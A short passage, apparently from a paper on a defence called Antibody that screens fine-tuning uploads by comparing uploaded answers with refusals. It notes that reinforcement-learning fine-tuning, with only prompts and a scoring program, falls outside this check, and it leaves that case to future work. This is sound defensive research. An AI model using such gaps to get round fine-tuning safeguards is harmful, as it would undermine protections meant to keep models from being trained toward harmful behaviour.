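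Reinforcement learning would need a different second layer. Antibody compares an uploaded answer with a refusal, but a customer who uses reinforcement learning may upload only prompts and a scoring program, with no answer to compare. Antibody leaves that case to future work.
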